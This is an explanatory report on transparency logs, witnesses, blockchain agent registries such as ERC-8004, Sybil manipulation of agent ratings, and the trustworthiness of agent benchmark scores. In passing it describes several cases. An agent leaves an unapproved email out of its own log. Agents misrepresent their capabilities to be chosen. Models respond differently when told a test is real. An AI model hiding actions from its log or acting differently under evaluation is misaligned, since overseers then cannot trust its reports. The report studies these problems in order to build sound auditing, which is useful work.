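The web has relied on logs like this for years. Websites prove their identity with certificates, which are unrelated to the safety certificates discussed so far. Hundreds of organisations, known as certificate authorities, can issue them, and a careless or hacked authority can issue one for somebody else's site. In 2011 attackers used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt that commits it to adding the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Site owners can then watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

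Certificate authorities take part in public logging because the major browsers require receipts, usually from at least two logs, and reject certificates without them. The browser makers also supervise the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near real-time checks that logs are available, include the certificates they issued receipts for, and remain consistent.

A safety record could copy this arrangement for benchmark results and certificates, because developers want to show those to buyers, and a buyer's software could reject any that lack a receipt. It would not work for incident reports, because developers don't need to present them to do business, so rejecting unlogged ones would achieve nothing.

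A public log also exposes false entries only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without permission. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to such certificates, yet it learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's system failed to alert on certificates for numerical addresses, and that the company had not turned on alerts for every domain because of too many false alarms. A small developer would probably do no better at monitoring a safety record for false reports about its agent.

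A dishonest log operator can also show different readers different versions of the log. The operator might show the victim of the misdirected payment all eight entries and show buyers a tree without entry 3. Both sets of proofs would succeed. Laurie and colleagues warn that, without a further mechanism, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses automated proofs to test which additions to Certificate Transparency remove the need to trust the logs. Chrome lets users send receipts to a monitor run by Google, which checks that the logs included the entries they issued receipts for, and this removes that need. "Gossip", in which participants compare the roots they have received, does not, because the roots still match if a log leaves an entry out of everyone's copy. A receipt for the missing entry would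 reveal the omission. A custodian should therefore give a signed receipt to anyone who files a report, and an outside body should be ready to check it.

Witnesses guard against conflicting versions of a log. A witness countersigns a root only after checking that it extends the last root it signed for that log. Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and readers accept only roots with 10 countersignatures. Two conflicting versions would need 20 countersignatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses never do, so it would take at least five dishonest ones. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) extends the idea to more than 3,000 witnesses, of whom as many as 1,000 could collude without success. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a version in which witnesses need not communicate with each other, which should make them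 easier to recruit.

This arithmetic assumes that witnesses fail independently. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 devices held by custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. A fault in that team's software could affect every device at once.

### A log or a blockchain

On a blockchain, many computers keep the same ledger and agree on what to add, so no single operator can show readers different versions. The choice between a blockchain and a ledger run by one operator affects who may add entries, what it costs, and what happens when an entry must be removed.

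A log's operator decides what to admit. Certificate Transparency logs take submissions from anyone, but each certificate must lead back to an authority that the log accepts, which keeps out spam. On a public blockchain, anyone who pays the fee can write, unless the program that manages the record sets conditions. This open access addresses Chishti and colleagues' worry about operators who leave entries out. With a receipt, a submitter can show that an operator accepted a report and then dropped it, but not that an operator refused one. Sending each report to several independent logs would probably solve most of the refusal problem without a blockchain.

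Cost is less of an obstacle to running a public log than it used to be. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, was paying nearly $1 million a year in cloud costs for its older logs. A newer design stores the log as files instead of in a database, and *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* (Valsorda) puts the cost of running one at $10,000 a year. A safety record would have far fewer entries than a certificate log. In a developer forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the blockchain standard for agent registries, one participant estimated a cost of 3 to 6 cents per record, or $30,000 to $60,000 for a million records. Whoever writes the records would pay this, and it covers a hash and a few short fields rather than a full report.

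Neither design lets anyone edit an old entry. When a software bug put incorrect data into a log run by the network operator IPng in 2025, IPng retired that log and started a replacement. The custodian can withdraw a false or defamatory report and hide it on its own website, but people who read the log directly will still find it.

Keeping the text out of the log altogether is safer. Sigsum, a log design for signed data, stores only 128 bytes per entry: a hash of the data, a hash of the signer's public key, and a signature, according to slides published by KTH, a Swedish university. A custodian could keep the reports elsewhere and delete one after a court order without breaking any proofs. Readers could not then tell whether the missing report was a lie or was true but embarrassing, so the custodian should log every removal, with the reason and who ordered it.

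The same method works for personal data if the custodian adds a long random value before hashing and destroys that value along with the text. Otherwise, anyone could hash every possible phone number until one matches. Deleting the original doesn't remove copies that other people hold. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reports taking an expired log offline while its archive remained available for anyone to download. An open blockchain has this problem from the start because all the participating computers hold copies.

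A log of hashes with outside witnesses seems the better choice for a custodian that expects court orders and deletion requests. A blockchain makes more sense if people expect the custodian to refuse entries, such as reports about the companies that fund it.

### An unaltered entry can still be false

Suppose a developer's agent scores 81 per cent on a benchmark and the developer signs a log entry claiming 94. The log includes the entry, the witnesses countersign the root, and every proof succeeds. Readers can be sure that the developer published this figure and has not changed it since, but not that it is true. The witnesses would not detect the false score because they never examine what the entries contain.

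Missing entries are even harder to notice. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, lists four, so one is missing from the log.

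Zhao proves that this is a general limit. If an agent sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have produced had it sent only approved emails, so nobody who reads only that log can justifiably conclude that the firm's claim is true. Supporting the claim requires a record that would show any violation and that neither the agent nor its operators write. A single email can refute the claim if a complete list of approvals contains no approval for that email.

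In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers made 28 false changes, including omissions, to the log an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a hash-chained ledger of agents' decisions. The experiment suggests that such a ledger would need outside sources as well as the agents' own accounts.

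Zhao also proposes that firms state their claims more exactly by specifying the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this standard because it specifies none of these. If a record is missing, the verdict may have to be "undecidable".

### Making a benchmark result harder to fake

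**Signed run logs** are the cheapest remedy, costing little beyond storage. The tester publishes the agent's version, the harness, the settings, and every task, answer and grade, then signs the file and enters its hash in the safety record. This proves that the tester vouched for these answers on the date the hash was entered, but the tester may still have invented them or signed only the best of twenty runs. Publishing the tasks also allows developers to train on them. If another company hosts the model, its server could log how many requests the tester sent, which would make hidden runs easier to spot, but a developer that hosts its own model has no outside company to keep that log.

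Repeat runs can catch invented answers. Zhao reran a test of rules that flag agents with more access than they need, using the same software versions, and got identical output, byte for byte. The run took about a second because it applied fixed rules to stored files. Agents are less predictable, and a full run can be expensive. If an agent has an independent 94 per cent chance of passing each of 500 tasks, two honest runs will differ by more than about three percentage points one time in twenty. A repeat would therefore expose a score inflated from 81 to 94 per cent, but not one inflated from 93 to 94.

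To save money, checkers can rerun a random sample of tasks, as a participant in the ERC-8004 discussion suggested. If 50 of the 500 answers are fake, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one; if ten are fake, the chance is about 65 per cent. A different answer on the rerun may only reflect randomness in the agent. A developer could also recognise the checkers and give them a more careful version of the agent.

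**Trusted hardware** can rule out that substitution. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't inspect. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that readers can trace to the manufacturer. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the tasks into such an area, run the benchmark and send the signed result to a public registry. The developer doesn't have to reveal the model, nor the auditor the tasks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar design in which outsiders can check that the approved model and prompt were loaded and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

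This requires suitable machines, the developer's cooperation and a new approved hash for every version. Readers also have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. The result applies to the copy in the sealed area, so customers know they are using the same one only if their service also runs on such hardware. Agents make this harder because they often call models and tools on other companies' machines. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets sealed areas on different makers' chips verify each other, and SVIP, a method for checking which model produced an output.

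**Zero-knowledge proofs** would let outsiders check a result mathematically instead of trusting the chip. A developer could publish a hash of its model, then prove that the model with that hash gave certain answers to certain tasks, without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Chishti and colleagues name this overhead as an obstacle but give no figures. The proof covers only the computation written into it, so it can't establish that a website the agent consulted was genuine or that customers get the same model.

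All four methods can accurately certify the result of a poor test. In the rerun that matched byte for byte, the tested rules scored 0.654 out of 1, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

### Which version, and who is responsible

A genuine score also has to stay linked to the right agent. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry in which each version of an agent has a manifest, a structured file listing its capabilities, permissions, dependencies and connection points. The registry uses the manifest's hash as its address, so any change to the manifest produces a new address. Benchmark results go into separate evidence records, each tied to one agent version and one manifest hash. A record includes the harness version, the settings and random seeds, hashes of the outputs and, optionally, attestations.

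If the invoice agent from the earlier example moved from version 3.1 to 3.2, its page would show no score for 3.2 until someone tested it. AgentHub also has an append-only log of each version's status, such as active, deprecated or revoked, with dates and reasons. Software that requests an agent from the registry should never receive a revoked version.

However, the hash covers what the publisher declared, not what runs on the publisher's server. In the ERC-8004 discussion, an AI developer raised the related objection that an agent's registered identity does not include its underlying language model, although a different model can change the agent's behaviour significantly. Another participant replied that users who need a particular model can require a repeat run or a hardware attestation, while others can rely on reputation. This is reasonable for a marketplace with many kinds of work,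 but weak for a safety record, because an agent's reputation may come from a model it no longer uses.

Hadfield and colleagues' bill of materials would name the model, but that solves only part of the problem because the agent's controls, such as requiring a person to approve payments, also matter. Zhao points out that draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, cover models and datasets but leave whole systems for later.

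In Hadfield and colleagues' licence-plate scheme, a neutral third party could hold the details that link an agent to a legal person and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm. Businesses could ignore the identifier for small transactions, or ask for proof of the agent's authority before a large one. The identifiers are "pairwise", which usually means that an agent has a different one for each counterparty. This protects privacy, but a custodian would need the registry's help to tell that two customers' reports concern the same agent.

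*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a blockchain registry with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, standard registration adds legal protections to encourage people to join, and full registration requires a bond and an agreed method for resolving disputes. The bond would give an injured customer some chance of compensation even if the agent's operator disappeared.

### AgentReputation's layers and cards

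AgentReputation, Chishti and colleagues' design, concerns what to do with entries once they exist. It has three layers:

- In the functional layer, task owners describe a job and how to check it, agents do the work, and verifiers assess the results.
- The reputation services layer collects the evidence, updates each agent's reputation cards, and applies rules about who gets which jobs.
- The storage layer combines distributed storage with a blockchain.

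Each check produces a record of the agent, the task, the method of checking and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The record goes on the agent's card for that type of work. The rules can then exclude an agent, limit its access to data, or require a deposit that it loses if it performs badly. A new agent might have to put up a larger deposit or start with tasks in an isolated test environment.

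The cards give more weight to stronger checks, but Chishti and colleagues only rank the methods, with expert review above automated tests, and do not give the numbers that weighting requires. Suppose agent X passes 38 of 40 automated tests and 3 of 5 expert reviews, while agent Y passes 34 of 40 and 5 of 5. X has the higher weighted pass rate if a review counts for less than two tests, and Y if it counts for more. They acknowledge that measuring strength is an open problem. Their records also have no separate field for the agent's version, so a card could carry over unchanged after an update. Adding AgentHub's manifest hashes would help.

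### What is in use and what exists on paper

Certificate Transparency works at the scale of the web, and software publishers use related tools. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists signed attestations in the package registries Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, and signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue since July 2025. These signatures help people who download a file, but not those who use a model through its developer's website. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* shows how users of the encryption program age can check a release against a log and two witnesses. Witness networks are less mature. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists working test and staging witnesses and a production witness under construction.

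The designs for agents have had much less testing. Zhao has not tested the method for auditing claims and illustrates it with an invented example. AgentReputation is a conceptual design, and the registration schemes by Werbach and by Hadfield and colleagues are proposals.

AgentHub has a prototype, but Pautsch and colleagues have tested only how well it helps people find agents. They describe manifest validation and the status log as parts of the prototype, yet they scheduled work on both for early 2026 in their roadmap. For the test, they registered eight agents and wrote 24 requests, each with one best match. A text search put the right agent first 83 per cent of the time, in about half a second. Interviewing the leading candidates lowered this to 74 per cent and took 101 seconds, though it put the right agent in the top three slightly more often. Pautsch and colleagues also noticed that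 agents could misrepresent their capabilities to be chosen, and plan to test whether requiring evidence prevents this.

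## Measurements of a working decentralised registry, ERC-8004

Most designs for recording agents' conduct have had little use, but ERC-8004 has been used enough for researchers to measure how an open registry works in practice. Its designers published a first draft in August 2025, and its contracts, the blockchain programs that run it, went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent or rate one, and no staff check the registrations or ratings.

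### Three registries and one rule

The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner. The number is a token that the owner can sell. It points to a registration file, kept outside the blockchain, that lists the agent's name, description and services, though the owner can leave the pointer empty. Ratings attach to the number, so they pass to whoever buys the token.

The reputation registry holds the ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might rerun a job with a deposit at risk, or verify a proof from trusted hardware, and then post the result.

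The reputation contract's one rule against self-rating rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to operate the agent. The contract can only compare addresses, so the owner can still rate the agent by creating a new address and sending it a little money.

An earlier version of *ERC-8004* required the agent's signed permission before a client could rate it. The designers acknowledged that this "only partially mitigates spam", and the deployed contracts don't require it. The requirement would not have stopped owners from inflating their agents' scores, because they could have authorised their own fake clients. It would have let agents block ratings from honest critics as well as hostile strangers.

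### From a rating to an average

Suppose a customer gives an invoice agent four stars out of five. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* converts stars to a scale of 0 to 100, so the customer's software sends the contract the agent's number, the tag "starred", the value 80 and the number of decimal places, which is zero. It would send an uptime of 99.77 per cent as 9977 with two decimal places.

The contract checks that the customer is not the agent's owner or operator, then stores the rating's value, decimal places and tags. The customer can add a link to a longer file describing the task and the payment, together with the file's hash. The link and hash go into the blockchain's event log, which people can search but other contracts can't read. The file stays outside the chain. If the customer later withdraws the rating, the contract marks it as revoked without deleting it. Anyone can attach a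 reply, such as evidence of a refund.

To get an average rating, a reader gives the contract the agent's number, a list of reviewers and, optionally, a tag. If the list contains this customer and two others who gave 90 and 100, the contract returns an average of 90. The list can't be empty. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a programming library, describes this requirement as a protection against Sybil attacks. But a reader can get a list of everyone who has rated the agent from the registry and submit it unchanged. The requirement therefore helps only readers who already know which reviewers to trust, and choosing those reviewers poses the same problem as choosing EigenTrust's starting points.

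Leaving out the tag can make the average meaningless because it can combine values in different units. For example, an uptime of 99.77 per cent and a response time of 560 milliseconds average to about 330.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings.

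| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
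| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent have no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83 per cent of agents have valid files, but few of those files declare a service. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears for 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

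The paper's abstract describes the 3, 4 and 15 per cent as agents with a "live" service endpoint, but the body of the paper counts services that the files declare. Xiong and colleagues checked whether they could retrieve each file, which doesn't show that the service answers requests, so the share of working agents could be lower. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

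Bulk registration is not always a sign of abuse. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. A custodian would be mistaken to count this as one operator with thousands of agents.

Xiong and colleagues checked whether each rating had a file that named a payment or a task, and almost none did. Some honest reviewers would have nothing to put there, since they can check whether an agent is reachable without buying anything. The researchers also found that about 94 per cent of reviewers on Base had never sent the kind of digital-dollar payment used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests. Those reviewers could have paid in some other way.

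The ratings also use incompatible scales. On Ethereum, reviewers used the tag "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, so a 4 could be good or terrible. Base had 764 values above 100, most of them revenue figures. Filtering by tag would remove the revenue figures but not separate the two kinds of review.

Comparing an agent's scores on different chains is a rough test of whether they measure anything about the agent. Of the agents registered on more than one chain, 159 had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the correlation between the two was close to zero (0.05). The reviewers may have been rating different qualities, but a buyer could not use the score on one chain to predict the score on the other.

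### How to move an average

Cheng and Friedman's theorem already implied that false identities could manipulate a plain average. The arithmetic shows how few ratings an attacker needs.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, so they add up to nm. If an attacker adds one rating, x, the new average is

(nm + x) / (n + 1)

Setting this equal to the attacker's target, τ, and solving for x gives

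x = (n + 1)τ − nm

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 60 can raise its average to 95 with a single rating of 795 (21 × 95 − 20 × 60). The contract would accept this rating because it allows values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. A long history of honest ratings doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can enter a larger number.

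Readers can block this attack by capping every rating at a maximum, V. The attacker then needs k ratings of V, enough to make

(nm + kV) / (n + k) ≥ τ

This rearranges to

k ≥ n(τ − m) / (V − τ)

If ratings are capped at 100, raising the average rating of the agent with 20 ratings from 60 to 90 takes 20 × 30 / 10 = 60 false ratings of 100. At the median fees, posting them would cost 16 cents on Base or $3.30 on Ethereum.

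Few agents have as many as 20 ratings. If an agent has only one rating, an 80, a single 100 raises its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues made this calculation for ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, and found that the median agent on each chain needed one maximum rating to reach 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

Damaging a good average takes fewer ratings than building one. If the lowest permitted rating is zero, lowering the average of n ratings from m to τ takes n(m − τ)/τ zeros. For twenty ratings, lowering the average from 90 to 60 takes ten zeros, while raising it from 60 to 90 takes sixty ratings of 100. A dishonest developer might therefore gain more by attacking a popular rival than by praising its own agent.

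The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is harder to move. One absurd value barely affects it, and an attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones to control it completely. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would still cost only $4 in fees on Base. For an agent with two honest ratings, three false ones are enough, and they cost less than a cent. The median makes manipulation much harder only where there are already many honest ratings or where each rating is expensive.

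In a safety record, the median can also hide rare disasters. If 95 customers give an agent 100 and five give it zero because it lost their money, the median is 100 and the average is 95. Neither is a clear warning. A reader would learn more from the five complaints than from any single score.

### Is there anything to gain?

To judge whether an attack would be worthwhile, Xiong and colleagues compared its cost with the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents to which they could attribute at least one payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. One false rating, which cost $0.0027, would push the median agent's score past 90, and that agent had received 259 times this amount.

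The ratio shows that the fee does not deter attackers, but not that they make a profit. Seventy cents is the agent's total income, not the amount an attacker could steal, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores changed what buyers did. However, the totals exclude payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments made through an escrow account.

### Finding false identities through their funding

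Someone has to send a new address some of the blockchain's currency before it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the address that first funded it, then to the address that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same source, including across chains, and flagged them as Sybils. They excluded funders that were contracts, which they regarded as infrastructure.

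Honest reviewers can also share a funder. Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly send many customers' withdrawals from one address. That address is often an ordinary account, so leaving out contracts wouldn't exclude it. An employer may also fund accounts for its staff, or a marketplace may cover newcomers' fees. Xiong and colleagues don't describe excluding exchanges or give a false-positive rate. The 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 per cent are therefore shares of reviewers with a common source of money, some of whom may be independent people. The test also misses attackers who fund each address from an unrelated source.

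Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that real customers would be unlikely to, which makes coordination much more plausible. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of the chain's ratings. Almost three-quarters of the group's ratings gave a score of 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. After that, 79 of the 80 made no more transactions.

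The coordinated reviewers' motives are less clear. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, the median agent that still had ratings lost 11 points on Ethereum, which is consistent with the flagged reviewers inflating scores. On BNB Smart Chain, the median agent gained 9.1 points, so the flagged reviewers had been pulling scores down. Some of these reviewers may have been rating agents in bulk to make a service look busy.

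Only 770 ratings on Base had proof of payment, and the funding test flagged 713 of them. Yet 669 of the 770 included a payment number that matched a real transaction, and all but one of those payments went to the escrow account of a single marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 612 flagged ratings therefore pointed to real payments. Operators may have been paying their own agents, reviewers may have copied other people's payment numbers, or many honest customers may have got their first funds from the same place. The funding data alone can't distinguish these explanations.

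### The designers' defence

The designers never offered the plain average as a measure of trust. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, they already expected most scoring to happen outside the blockchain, so that different services could develop more sophisticated methods. The later specification warns that false identities can inflate scores, and describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. The designers expect other services to judge the reviewers.

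Some services do this on a small scale. Quicknode (2026) runs a registry explorer whose score leaves out revoked ratings, values outside 0 to 100, and tags that don't look like scores. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets its own format for ratings and keeps a list of trusted reviewers. In the developer forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the builder of the payment wallet CardZero describes a parallel registry that deliberately has no overall score. Each rating in it includes the hash of a published set of scoring rules, so readers can tell which rules the reviewer used.

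Xiong and colleagues reply that the broader system of trusted reviewers does not yet exist, and that outside services have to work with the same poor data. Filtering by tag doesn't make inconsistent scales comparable, and a formula can't establish whether a rating without evidence came from a customer. This seems right about the ratings in the registry so far. A service that recruits its own reviewers could avoid much of the problem, but readers would then have to trust that service.

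### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes, which they have not built or tested. They sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper in response to its comments.

The simplest improvement is a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide empty registrations and give them no reputation. This would remove a lot of clutter with little effort. The test would have to send requests to the declared service as well as check the registration file, and even then a simple program could answer for thousands of fake agents.

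A shared list of tags would state each tag's unit and range, and whether higher is better. The contract would then reject a rating of 795 on a scale of 0 to 100. This is probably the most useful early fix, because it would block the single-rating attack and make honest ratings comparable, but someone would need to maintain the list. The proposed "overall" tag would mix an agent's safety with its price and convenience, so a safety record would need tags for specific failures.

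Xiong and colleagues also want the registry to offer a safer default score that uses a median or discards extreme values, and limits how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer can currently dominate an agent's score; on Base, a single address rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit per address would stop that reviewer, but an attacker could spread the ratings across 1,181 addresses, so the limit also requires a way to recognise false identities.

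Their fourth proposal is to require each rating to refer to a payment or a confirmed task, or at least to label the ratings that do. The registry would have to check that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. This would stop people from copying payment numbers, but not from paying themselves. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft internet standard, reports measurements over 280 days in which 21 per cent of agent payments were classified as fictitious and another 64 per cent as transfers within linked groups of accounts.

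*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, later updated with data to September 2026) found that one x402 payment contract on Base had handled 432,913 payments worth $130,171 in total, of which $103,687 moved on a single day. Much of that day's traffic came from a payment of $9,997 that accounts repeatedly split in half and passed on. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent, so someone could buy proof of payment from their own agent for almost nothing and get the money back.

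For a safety record, labelling reports that have proof of payment is better than requiring proof from everyone. A researcher who finds a flaw in an agent, or a bystander whose data it leaked, may never have paid for it. Honest customers can also fail a payment check. One participant in the forum discussion points out that when a regulated company holds a firm's keys, the payment may carry the company's signature instead of the firm's.

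The fifth repair would make ratings cost more as their influence grows, either by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute against them succeeds, or by weighting each rating by how much the reviewer has paid. This directly addresses how cheap false ratings are, much as *AgentValve* limits trust by tying it to money. But weighting by payment gives large customers more say, and a deposit could deter someone whose complaint is true but hard to prove. Someone also has to decide disputes, which AgentBond, a project described in the forum, leaves to a majority of three reviewers. Readers would need a reason to trust those reviewers.

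Xiong and colleagues suggest a default Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funding source or verified identity, limits each group's influence, and extends the ban on self-rating to every address in the owner's funding group. This would catch careless attackers, but more careful ones would fund their addresses through a large exchange, and limiting the exchange's group would also restrict its honest customers. Grouping by verified identity would work better, but it would bring back the authority that an open registry was supposed to avoid.

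### Growth since May, and the missing registry

Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 submitted ratings as of 1 September 2026. Only 21,872 addresses had written these ratings, an average of 23 each. A single address had written all the ratings on the Gnosis chain.

The growth was uneven. Registrations on BNB Smart Chain rose from 90,145 in May to 324,450, but ratings there rose only from 29,444 to 29,626. On Base, ratings rose to roughly 460,000, nearly four times the May figure. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the funding test or look for evidence of interactions, so the shares that Xiong and colleagues found in May may no longer hold.

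Shen and colleagues also distinguish two ways people inflate registration counts. On BNB Smart Chain and Monad, many addresses register about one agent each, which would fit people hoping to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit per address would not stop the inflation on BNB Smart Chain and Monad, and checking that each address belongs to a different person would not stop it on Avalanche. Shen and colleagues think registration fees would not work on Avalanche either, though a substantial fee for every agent would presumably discourage anyone from registering dozens.

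The validation registry still does not appear to be on a main network. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists it only on test networks, pending work on the process for hardware attestations. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment by 13 May. In June the official list of contracts added the 0G network, where 0G Labs (2026) names only an identity and a reputation registry. Shen and colleagues' September counts also cover only the identity and reputation registries, the two they found to have activity on the blockchain.

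The missing registry is the one meant for work where mistakes are most serious. Even once it is available, its results will need careful reading, because under the published specification only an agent's owner or operator can request a check, and they choose the validator. An owner could pick a lenient validator or submit only the jobs that went well.

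## Tests of whether benchmark scores can be trusted

Benchmark scores can be misleading, even though every agent gets the same tasks and a program marks the results. The program can make mistakes or be easy to fool, the answers can leak, and developers can still choose to publish only their agents' best results. Researchers have looked for all of these problems, mostly in benchmarks of capability rather than safety.

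### How a benchmark produces a number

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. For its airline tasks, the harness sets up a simulated booking database and gives the agent some rules, a set of tools and a customer with a request. When the agent has finished, the scorer, which is the part of the harness that marks the work, compares the database with the correct final version. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Other scorers run tests on code the agent has written, look for the right answer in its reply, or ask another language model to judge.

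The score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of solving a task on each try has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding every time. A buyer worried about safety needs a measure closer to the second, because an agent that gets only one payment in four right is not safe.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks using various scaffolds. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On one web-browsing benchmark, two agents' scores differed by two percentage points, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. In 21 of 36 comparisons, making a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800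 in fees to model providers. At that price, a custodian could check a few agents itself, but checking 1,000 would cost about $800,000 before any repeat runs.

### Does a safety score measure safety?

A capability benchmark measures whether an agent can do a job, while a safety benchmark measures whether it avoids causing harm, either during ordinary work or when someone asks for something harmful. An agent can do well on a safety benchmark because it is incompetent. Suppose agent A pays 90 per cent of genuine invoices and 9 per cent of fraudulent ones, while agent B pays 20 per cent of genuine invoices and 4 per cent of fraudulent ones. B has the better safety score, but it also fails to pay most genuine invoices. If fraudulent invoices are as easy to process as genuine ones, A pays one in ten of the fraudulent invoices it is able to pay, and B pays one in five.

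Capability can also raise a safety score, since a better model may be better at spotting a fraud. If capability scores predicted safety scores almost perfectly across many agents, buyers would learn little from the safety benchmark. Some evidence suggests that safety scores reflect more than ability. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0 per cent on average. When the researchers added that the situation was real, compliance fell to 12.2 per cent. The models had the same abilities both times, so their scores must also have depended on how they responded to the wording. This does not show that the scores predict harm in actual use.

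Capability benchmarks often ignore safety. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. They found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which would be a serious failure for a customer but lowers the agent's score no more than any other mistake.

### Faulty tasks and faulty marking

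*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a valid score. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the scorer should pass the work if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific questions and adds others about how a benchmark's makers report its results and limitations. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the scoring in seven, and with the reporting in all ten.

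Some of the errors were large. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 38 per cent, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent. This is because 38 per cent of the tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the right response is to leave the database alone. On a safety benchmark that counts only harmful actions, an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. A custodian should therefore ask for the do-nothing score alongside any safety result, as well as a measure of how much useful work the agent did.

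Scores can also be too low. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke when the websites they used changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Someone comparing that score with an older one might wrongly conclude that agents had got worse.

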